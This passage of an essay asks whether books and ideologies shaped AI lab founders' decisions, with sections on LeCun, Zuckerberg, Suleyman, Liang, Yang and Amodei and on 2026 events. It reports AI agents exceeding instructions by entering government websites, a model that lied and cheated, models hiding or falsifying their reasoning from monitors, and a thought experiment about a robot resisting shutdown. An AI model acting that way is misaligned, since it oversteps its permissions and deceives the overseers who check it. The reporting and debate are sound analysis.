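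The parts of this story that can be checked are accurate. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* identifies the book as *Language and Learning*, edited by Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini and published in French in 1979, when LeCun was a student. In one chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Seymour Papert (1980) challenges Chomsky's doubt that anyone would produce an informative general theory of learning. LeCun has said elsewhere that Papert's contribution introduced him to the perceptron, a simple learning machine from the 1950s, and that he then looked for research on it. Papert, however, had co-written a 1969 book on the perceptron's limitations that helped discourage other researchers from studying it.

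Language Log adds that the young LeCun seems to have mistakenly thought Chomsky believed knowledge is innate. It describes Chomsky instead as a rationalist, someone who thinks knowledge comes from reason more than from the senses, but concedes that Chomsky himself has often been misleading about this. The mistake hardly affects LeCun's story, since the book gave him a subject to study.

On the separate question of whether superintelligence would be dangerous, LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually but doubts they will want power. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, though the cleverest people are often not the ones who most want to rule. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals who competed for rank and mates, and nobody needs to build it into a machine.

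This is a good answer to films about vengeful robots but not to Bostrom, whose paper-clip machine has no drive to dominate either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made that point to LeCun online the same year. He described a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, but which has the same reason as the paper-clip machine to stop anybody switching it off. LeCun replied that an engineer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine that goal without any safeguards, and that people could add more when they saw bad behaviour. So he and Russell disagree about whether engineers would notice the problem in time and whether the machine would let them correct it.

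In a 2022 paper LeCun proposed a design in which engineers would permanently fix some of a machine's basic goals, so that learning couldn't change them. Large language models don't work like that, and he considers them hard to control and a dead end. His reassurance therefore applies best to a kind of machine that the leading labs aren't building. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

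LeCun's main fear is that a few companies will control the AI systems through which everybody gets information. At Meta he argued for publishing models' *weights*, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computers run or adapt a model. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and allowed most commercial uses. LeCun's support for publishing weights depends partly on his beliefs about superintelligence, because someone who shared Bostrom's fears would hesitate to publish weights that nobody could take back.

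### Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg made the final decision to give Llama away, and he did it for business reasons. In a July 2024 letter he wrote that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor again. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost less by giving them away than OpenAI would have.

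Zuckerberg also read Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, the last book on his 2015 reading list. Shortform quotes him as saying that the year's books had left him with "a greater sense of hope and optimism". He was already optimistic about technology, and in 2017 he called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". That remark is consistent with Deutsch's views, but he had started his AI lab before he read either this book or *The Player of Games*, which was on the same list, so neither can explain why he started it.

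In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a Meta letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in which he imagined everyone having their own superintelligence, perhaps in glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with AI as "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society". He thought it would probably be settled by the end of the decade which of these futures people got.

Like OpenAI's founders in 2015, Zuckerberg wants to spread the technology widely so that nobody monopolises it. But a billion people whose superintelligences all run on Meta's computers would still depend on Meta. Publishing the weights would have partly solved this, but in the same letter he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) took this as a sign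 that the company might be preparing to publish less.

A year later, in August 2026, Zuckerberg sounded keener on openness. He wrote a 6,500-word essay in favour of open-source AI, which critics derided as fantastical, according to Fortune (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) reported that he wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed" rather than reserved for a select few. His stated belief in spreading AI widely changed little between the letter and the essay, so we can't use it to predict which models Meta will publish.

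### Suleyman's containment

Mustafa Suleyman came to AI from activism. He left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. He then worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London and co-founded a consultancy that brought opposing groups together to work on social problems. He was a family friend of Hassabis. At DeepMind, he oversaw the practical uses of AI and much of the company's thinking about ethics.

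One of his main projects was an app that alerted hospital doctors to patients with failing kidneys. It was an unusual choice for a lab set on superintelligence, but makes more sense for someone who wanted to be useful soon. Though well meant, the project was not careful about consent. In 2017 Britain's data regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

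In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, Suleyman argues that useful technologies almost always get cheaper and spread, whatever their inventors want. He therefore expects AI and synthetic biology to give small groups the power to do enormous harm. Governments might fail to stop these groups, or might stop them only by watching everybody. Suleyman thinks people have to find a narrow path between catastrophe and a surveillance state, and he calls this the problem of containment. His proposals include audits, treaties and the use of bottlenecks such as advanced chips to buy time.

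Bostrom worried most about what goals a machine would have, whereas Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* starts with who will have the technology and what institutions can do about them. That focus may reflect his earlier work in local government. The book came out in 2023, 13 years after he helped found DeepMind, so it is evidence of his views by then, not of why he started the company.

By November 2025, Suleyman was also writing about machines that escape control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he asked what kind of AI the world really wants. In a shorter article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he rejects a system that could "endlessly improve and run away with itself". He wants superintelligence limited to particular fields and permanently subordinate to people, and he appeals to the humanist tradition's record of protecting human dignity. His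 position is nearly the opposite of Larry Page's idea of machines as humanity's successors.

Suleyman said he would give up some capability to keep people in control. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that developing AI at any cost would be "a crazy suicide mission". This trade-off is difficult because some of the most useful abilities are general. A system that designs new medicines has to read research, write programs and plan experiments, and it could use each of these abilities for other tasks.

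Suleyman announced Microsoft's superintelligence team that month, just after Microsoft and OpenAI changed their deal. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI on its own and to limit the size of the models it trained, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman's philosophy doesn't explain why he announced the team then, but it may affect what the team builds. The best evidence of that would be a profitable system that Microsoft could release and didn't.

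### Liang's curiosity

Much less is on record about the Chinese founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has given two long interviews, both to the same journalist. Beyond those, people rely on a leaked transcript that he hasn't confirmed. It isn't clear from these sources whether he has read Bostrom, Yudkowsky or Kurzweil.

Liang Wenfeng wrote the preface to the Chinese edition of Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*, according to MoneyWeek's *Deepseek's Liang Wenfeng*. The book is about Jim Simons, a mathematician who got very rich by using computers to find patterns in share prices. Liang wrote that when work was difficult he thought of Simons's words, "There must be a way to model prices", according to PrivacyTools' *Liang Wenfeng*. Liang's own hedge fund, High-Flyer, worked on the same principle. He hasn't said that Simons gave him the idea of modelling language, though believing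 that prices can be modelled could easily lead to believing that language can be too.

Liang said in his first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), that he started DeepSeek mainly out of curiosity. He wanted to test a conjecture that human thinking is essentially a language process, and that human-like AGI might therefore emerge from language models. He said that insiders were shocked in 2012, when Sutskever and his colleagues won an image-recognition contest, and that GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that AI would need a lot of computing power.

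His spending supports this account. High-Flyer went from 100 graphics cards in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019 and about 10,000 in 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for investing alone. He compared the purchase to buying a piano, which you do because you can afford it and have people at home who are eager to play. (When High-Flyer announced its plans for a large model, it quoted the film director François Truffaut's advice to be insanely ambitious and insanely sincere. The interview's translator couldn't confirm that Truffaut ever said it.)

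Liang said in a July 2024 interview that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come "in our lifetimes". ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which translated the interview, points out that the company's mission statement mentions curiosity about AGI but not safety. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors in 2026. A sales pitch is weak evidence of what a founder fears, but Amodei warned of catastrophe in his own company's prospectus.

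In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang comes close to I. J. Good's argument without mentioning him. He says the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one faster. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly, but thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research. The main obstacle, he says, is that models can't yet keep learning after their training. He considers world models, the basis of LeCun's new company, irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence.

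Liang has published the weights of DeepSeek's main models. In 2023 he explained that he didn't want a few companies to monopolise the technology. A year later he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said it earned the company respect and attracted talented people. He also thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage, and promised to continue publishing them. The policy isn't purely generous, since business customers still pay DeepSeek to run its models. But it fits his beliefs, because he sees AGI as a scientific puzzle and rarely mentions its dangers, so he has little reason to keep the solution secret.

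### Yang's endless mountain

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023, credits a novel with his choice of career. He was studying thermodynamics at Tsinghua University when he read about a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel and liked the idea of writing code late at night, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026). He switched to computer science. The company's Chinese name, which means "the dark side of the moon", comes from the Pink Floyd album.

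Yang Zhilin learned his approach to AI at work. In February 2024 he told the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, in a conversation translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, that his time at Google from 2018 had freed him from "detailed woodcarving", his term for endless small improvements to a model. He agreed with a saying that if scaling can solve a problem, you shouldn't use a new algorithm. He admired OpenAI for betting on scaling before others did, and recalled that many people who talked to Sutskever in the company's early years thought Sutskever was crazy. He called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years.

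Because of ChatGPT, he became convinced that he could raise the money. One night in the United States, he calculated that he needed at least $100 million within a few months. He thought investors would have refused in January 2023, before they had grasped ChatGPT's importance, and that April would have been too late.

Yang was reading Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* when he gave an interview after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, according to The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*. He repeated Deutsch's two sentences about problems and said they should be carved in stone. That image is also Deutsch's, so Yang had evidently read at least that part. The book gave him a better way to describe something he was already doing. More than a year earlier, he had compared his company to a climber on an unknown snowy mountain, and now he said he hoped the mountain had no end.

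He also said that AGI might be a direction rather than a step reached overnight. Asked whether AI would destroy civilisation, he said he didn't think so. He accepted that there was some risk but thought people could do a lot about it. In January 2026 he told a Beijing conference that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear mustn't stop progress. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he was quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot.

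Altman, Zuckerberg and Yang have all praised or quoted Deutsch, but have disagreed about how dangerous AI is and how much of it to publish. Deutsch doubted that language models would lead to general intelligence. His book seems to appeal to people who already want to build things.

Moonshot published the weights of K2 and of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that followed in July 2026. Competition probably explains this better than Deutsch's ideas do. The company had spent heavily on attracting users to its chatbot until DeepSeek's success in early 2025 turned investors' attention back to models. Moonshot then cut its advertising, dropped the model it was working on and put its resources into K2. In March 2026 Yang said that open models were becoming a standard and that chip makers often had to use them to demonstrate their hardware, according to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026).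 Publishing the weights has also given Moonshot influence abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor had acknowledged building one of its main products on K2.5.

Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social media account. His remarks about Deutsch come from a single conversation more than two years after he started the company.

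## Whether the ideas caused the choices

A favourite book is a poor guide to what a founder will do, as the differences among Deutsch's admirers show. People who have studied the labs disagree about how much the ideas mattered, and there are at least four explanations.

### Four explanations

In his 2026 book *The AGI Chronicles*, the journalist Kevin Roose looks for what motivates Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Roose as arguing that "you can fully trace" Amodei's warnings of catastrophe to the atomic bomb. Amodei used to give every new employee a copy of Rhodes's history of the bomb, and he believes he must build the dangerous technology before reckless people do. On this account, Amodei came to believe ideas he had read and acted on them.

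Alternatively, people who already wanted to build AI may have picked books that suited them. Hinton didn't need a philosophy to find the prospect of discovery "too sweet". We would expect readers looking for encouragement to ignore the warnings in science fiction, as Lepore says founders do.

Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, thinks the belief in AGI serves to justify what the companies do. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* (Bellan, 2025) explains her comparison of AI companies, which promise AGI that will benefit all humanity, with colonial empires, which promised to save souls while they extracted resources. Hao told the news outlet Drilled that AGI is a vague goal because scientists don't agree on what human intelligence is, and that executives use the vagueness to get past obstacles. They might talk to a legislator about cures for cancer and to an investor about profits.

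Hao attributes only part of this to cynicism. She describes "quasi-religious" movements around AGI, and told Big Think that Altman uses a similar sense of purpose to keep his employees aligned. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she says it is really hard to tell what he himself believes. She also cites a survey in which about 75 per cent of long-standing AI researchers outside industry doubted that the field was on a path to AGI. Their doubt made it easier in 2025 to treat AGI as a sales story. That is harder now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, although a company can still use a realistic goal as an excuse.

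The last explanation is that the founders' ideas belong to a single ideology, and that this ideology drives the whole race.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. They coined "TESCREAL" from the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres sets out the thesis in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

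Transhumanism is central to the movements Torres describes. Extropianism was its first organised form. Singularitarians expect the singularity to bring abundance, and cosmists want people to merge with machines and spread through space. Rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, try to reason better, and effective altruists apply similar methods to ethics. Torres argues that these movements have shared members from the start, and that they also share a vision of trillions of people living very long lives in space, which superintelligence looks like the quickest way to achieve. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but thinks the ideology matters just as much.

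Gebru and Torres trace this vision to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also points out that Bostrom's list of existential risks included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, adds that racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the language of "safety" helps it evade accountability. Gebru and Torres's paper also makes a more practical argument, which does not depend on the link to eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined.

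In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) attacks much the same dreams, including escape from death and endless growth, and connects them with "oligarchic power". In Harvard's *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* (2025), he says that billionaires know no more about the future than anyone else. He may well be right, but his criticism doesn't explain why anyone started a lab, since false beliefs can motivate people as strongly as true ones.

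The best-known reply to Gebru and Torres is that they lump together people who disagree. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, compares Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Both men assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon get very strange and that AI will largely determine it. A medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats all believe in elections, but would be wrong to conclude that they belonged to one party. Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice these shared assumptions, but objects to treating everybody who accepts one of the seven ideas as a believer in all of them.

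Torres fears that longtermists could justify almost anything for the sake of a vast future population. Brennan answers that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to threaten human extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their ethics. Legg's history fits Brennan's argument, because a forecast shaped his plans long before longtermism had a name.

Brennan's complaint also points to a problem with the thesis as an explanation. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the movements, including both Yudkowsky and Altman. If the same ideology leads one man to build AGI and another to demand a ban, it can't explain why anybody chose to build. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* narrows the question to the beliefs of the people spending billions on AGI. That excludes Yudkowsky but includes Zuckerberg, who has only slight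 ties to the seven movements.

The link with eugenics is even weaker evidence of motive. Hao told Drilled that attempts to measure and rank human intelligence have "always" had dark motives, but Alfred Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. An idea's origins don't show what a founder wanted, though they might affect how engineers define intelligence, which is worth checking.

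### What to look for

If one of these explanations is right, the founders' history should show it.

| If this is right | We should find |
|---|---|
| The ideas moved the founders | Beliefs on record before the decision, and choices that cost the founders something |
| Builders picked congenial books | Ambitions older than the reading, and similar labs from founders who read other things |
| The ideas are a justification | Grand talk mostly in front of investors, recruits and regulators, with few costly choices |
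| One ideology drives the race | Founders who share it acting alike, and differently from founders who don't |

Whether the ideas caused a choice may also depend on the choice. Founders first decided to build AGI, then decided how to govern a lab, and then when to release each model, often years apart and under different pressures.

### Deciding to build

The evidence that ideas caused the founders' choices is strongest for DeepMind. Legg published his forecast before the company existed, when believing in AGI brought neither money nor respect, so he had nothing to gain by pretending to believe in it. The evidence is weaker for Hassabis, because he had wanted to work on AI since his teens.

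Most of the later labs had more ordinary reasons to exist. Facebook's lab opened the year after neural networks won the image-recognition contest. Musk, Liang and Yang all started AI companies in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success. A reader could guess most of these dates from when the technology began to work, without knowing what the founders had read. Zuckerberg and Liang also wanted advanced AI, though neither is known to have been influenced by the AI-risk literature.

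OpenAI is an intermediate case. Altman endorsed Bostrom's argument in writing before he proposed the lab, but it led him to call for regulation. His rivalry with Google explains his later decision to start a lab better than Bostrom's book does.

In Amodei's case, the strongest cause may be his father's death. Riccardo Amodei died a few years before a new treatment that saves about 45 more of every 100 patients with his disease. Amodei had gone to Princeton to study theoretical physics, but he switched to biology after his father died. Later, at Stanford, he studied proteins in and around tumours and decided that the problems were "beyond human scale". He told Big Technology that they needed hundreds or thousands of researchers, and that AI seemed the only technology that might do their work.

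Amodei's change of subject is better evidence than a remembered book, because he made it at the time and it affected years of his life. It also suggests that Kurzweil, whom he had apparently read by then, mattered less. But the loss of a parent to a disease that doctors later learn to cure can't fully explain his path, since many people experience this and very few of them start AI labs. He also needed to see the smooth trends at Baidu, and even then he was unsure about OpenAI when it began and spent ten months at Google before joining.

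His father's death explains why Amodei wanted AI soon, but not why he feared it. At Google he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave, and Clark told Big Technology that Amodei's concern about safety came from looking at the technology and assuming it would work. Rhodes's book may have given him a way to think about the danger, but Roose's "fully" is too strong. Amodei says he warns about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

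Fear of AI also helped to build it, though nobody planned this. According to *Gods and Demons*, OpenAI's research on scaling laws, on models that write code, and on learning from human feedback all began as safety projects. (In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.) Together these projects produced the language models that made OpenAI rich, and many of the safety-minded researchers felt that Altman had turned their work against its purpose. This is a more concrete version of the charge that Yudkowsky's warnings sped up the race, because the safety researchers made things the company could use.

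### Deciding who controls the lab

Reading seems to have made more difference to how founders organised their labs. DeepMind's founders spent years on Project Mario, OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic set up a trust to choose directors. Zuckerberg and Liang don't appear to have tried anything similar. These arrangements could have made it harder to raise money or satisfy an owner, so a founder who cared only about profit had little reason to want them, except to attract recruits.

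Private letters also count against the view that the talk of danger was only for show. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman privately warned Musk of an "AGI dictatorship". Hao could reply that people come to believe their own justifications. That probably happened to some who joined later, but OpenAI had hardly anything to sell in 2017.

Her argument about the conclusion the founders drew is stronger. She writes that both the people who fear AGI and those who want it as fast as possible claim moral authority to keep AI under their own control. Altman, Musk and Amodei each decided that the danger called for a new lab with himself at or near the top. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. Huang was not neutral, since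 Amodei wanted to restrict Nvidia's sales to China. Still, ambition probably helped lead so many founders to this conclusion, since running a lab is the response to a dangerous technology that ambitious people would enjoy most.

The cost of computing then weakened most of these arrangements. DeepMind sold itself to Google, and OpenAI set up a company that could take Microsoft's money. Anthropic had hoped to stay below 150 employees, and Schmidt remembers Amodei promising to run a very small company. By 2025 Anthropic was discussing investment with Gulf states whose money it had seemed to want to avoid. Amodei told his staff that these states had $100 billion or more to invest and could help keep Anthropic at the frontier. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

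Either greed or sincere belief would be enough to explain this. Someone who thinks the world is safer with a careful lab in front can justify taking money from almost any investor, because falling behind would be worse. The idea that led Amodei to set up Anthropic's safeguards also gave him a reason to relax them, as when the company dropped its promise to pause.

### Deciding when to release

Competition has had the most influence over release dates. According to VandeHei's summary of Roose, Hassabis expected scientists and world leaders to oversee AI in a laboratory and to show it to the public only after it had solved some big problems. That plan ended when ChatGPT came out and Google needed a rival product. Hassabis had to compete in a race he hadn't wanted, using a method he had doubted.

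OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is a harder case, because the company did stop for a while. It released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that within days Altman was talking to his staff about a voluntary pause that rival labs would join. Employees had resigned, and warnings from former researchers had spread widely online. Amodei then published a plan to slow AI development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to one of the plan's proposals, which was to give outside evaluators their own offices, badges and laptops inside the companies.

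On 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission. On 28 September OpenAI said it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

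Shelving a finished model costs money, so OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence of its sincerity. The cost was fairly low, though. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of the pause. OpenAI's own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, so training less may have cost it little at the time. And it made the announcement about GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives met President Trump, when it helped to look responsible.

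It is hard to see what any book contributed to OpenAI's pause. A company whose software had broken into government websites would probably have paused no matter what its founders had read, much as a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes. The way OpenAI resumed also owes more to its habit of releasing, learning and repairing than to Bostrom's warning that a machine which fails one test and passes the next may only have learned how to pass.

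*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared executives would choose profit over safety.

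Since the employees and executives worked in the same places and knew the same arguments, reading probably doesn't explain why they disagreed. Their jobs might, because executives answer to investors. But many employees also own shares, which makes their doubts more believable. The people who talk to a reporter may also be unusually worried. Anthropic replied that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Saying a model is "too dangerous to release" is awkward for Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public and needs products to sell, though a sceptic could still call it a boast.

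### The November dispute

That same week the heads of the labs argued about how much authority people should hand over to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give such systems authority. An old company slide that came out in a lawsuit described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei said in February that people should want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day lead research projects and give orders to the humans on them.

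Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Musk repeated his prediction that humans would end up "like pet Labradors".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug, which could save many lives. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Suleyman took Amodei's side, according to *Amodei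 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply. For example, a system that decides which patient gets the last intensive-care bed is both carrying out a medical task and exercising power over people.

The labs' leaders disagree about whether people should stay in charge, which would be unlikely if a single ideology drove the labs. Gebru and Torres could answer that the leaders all still expect superintelligence and intend to build it. That is true, but it is a shared premise of the kind Brennan describes, and people who accept it can still disagree about the most important political question.

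Amodei's earlier remarks sound a little like Banks's Culture. But he argues from cars and medicines, and he could have reached that view without reading a novel, because his father died a few years before a cure. Altman's position is harder to trace to any belief, since he once told Joe Rogan that an AI president might be a good idea. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash, which may better explain what Altman said in November. Wang's view suits Meta, which wants to sell everyone a personal superintelligence. Amodei also had commercial reasons to speak up. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than a week, and they fell below their first-day price on the day he replied. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his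 previous remarks.

The companies differ less in practice than these statements suggest. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its codebase in September, and AI writes most of the code at the other leading labs too. Amodei also said it may make sense to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself. Such a limit would badly hurt Anthropic, because its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is to have AI build better AI. If the company accepted one before its rivals did, that would be much stronger evidence of what Amodei believes than his reply to Axios.
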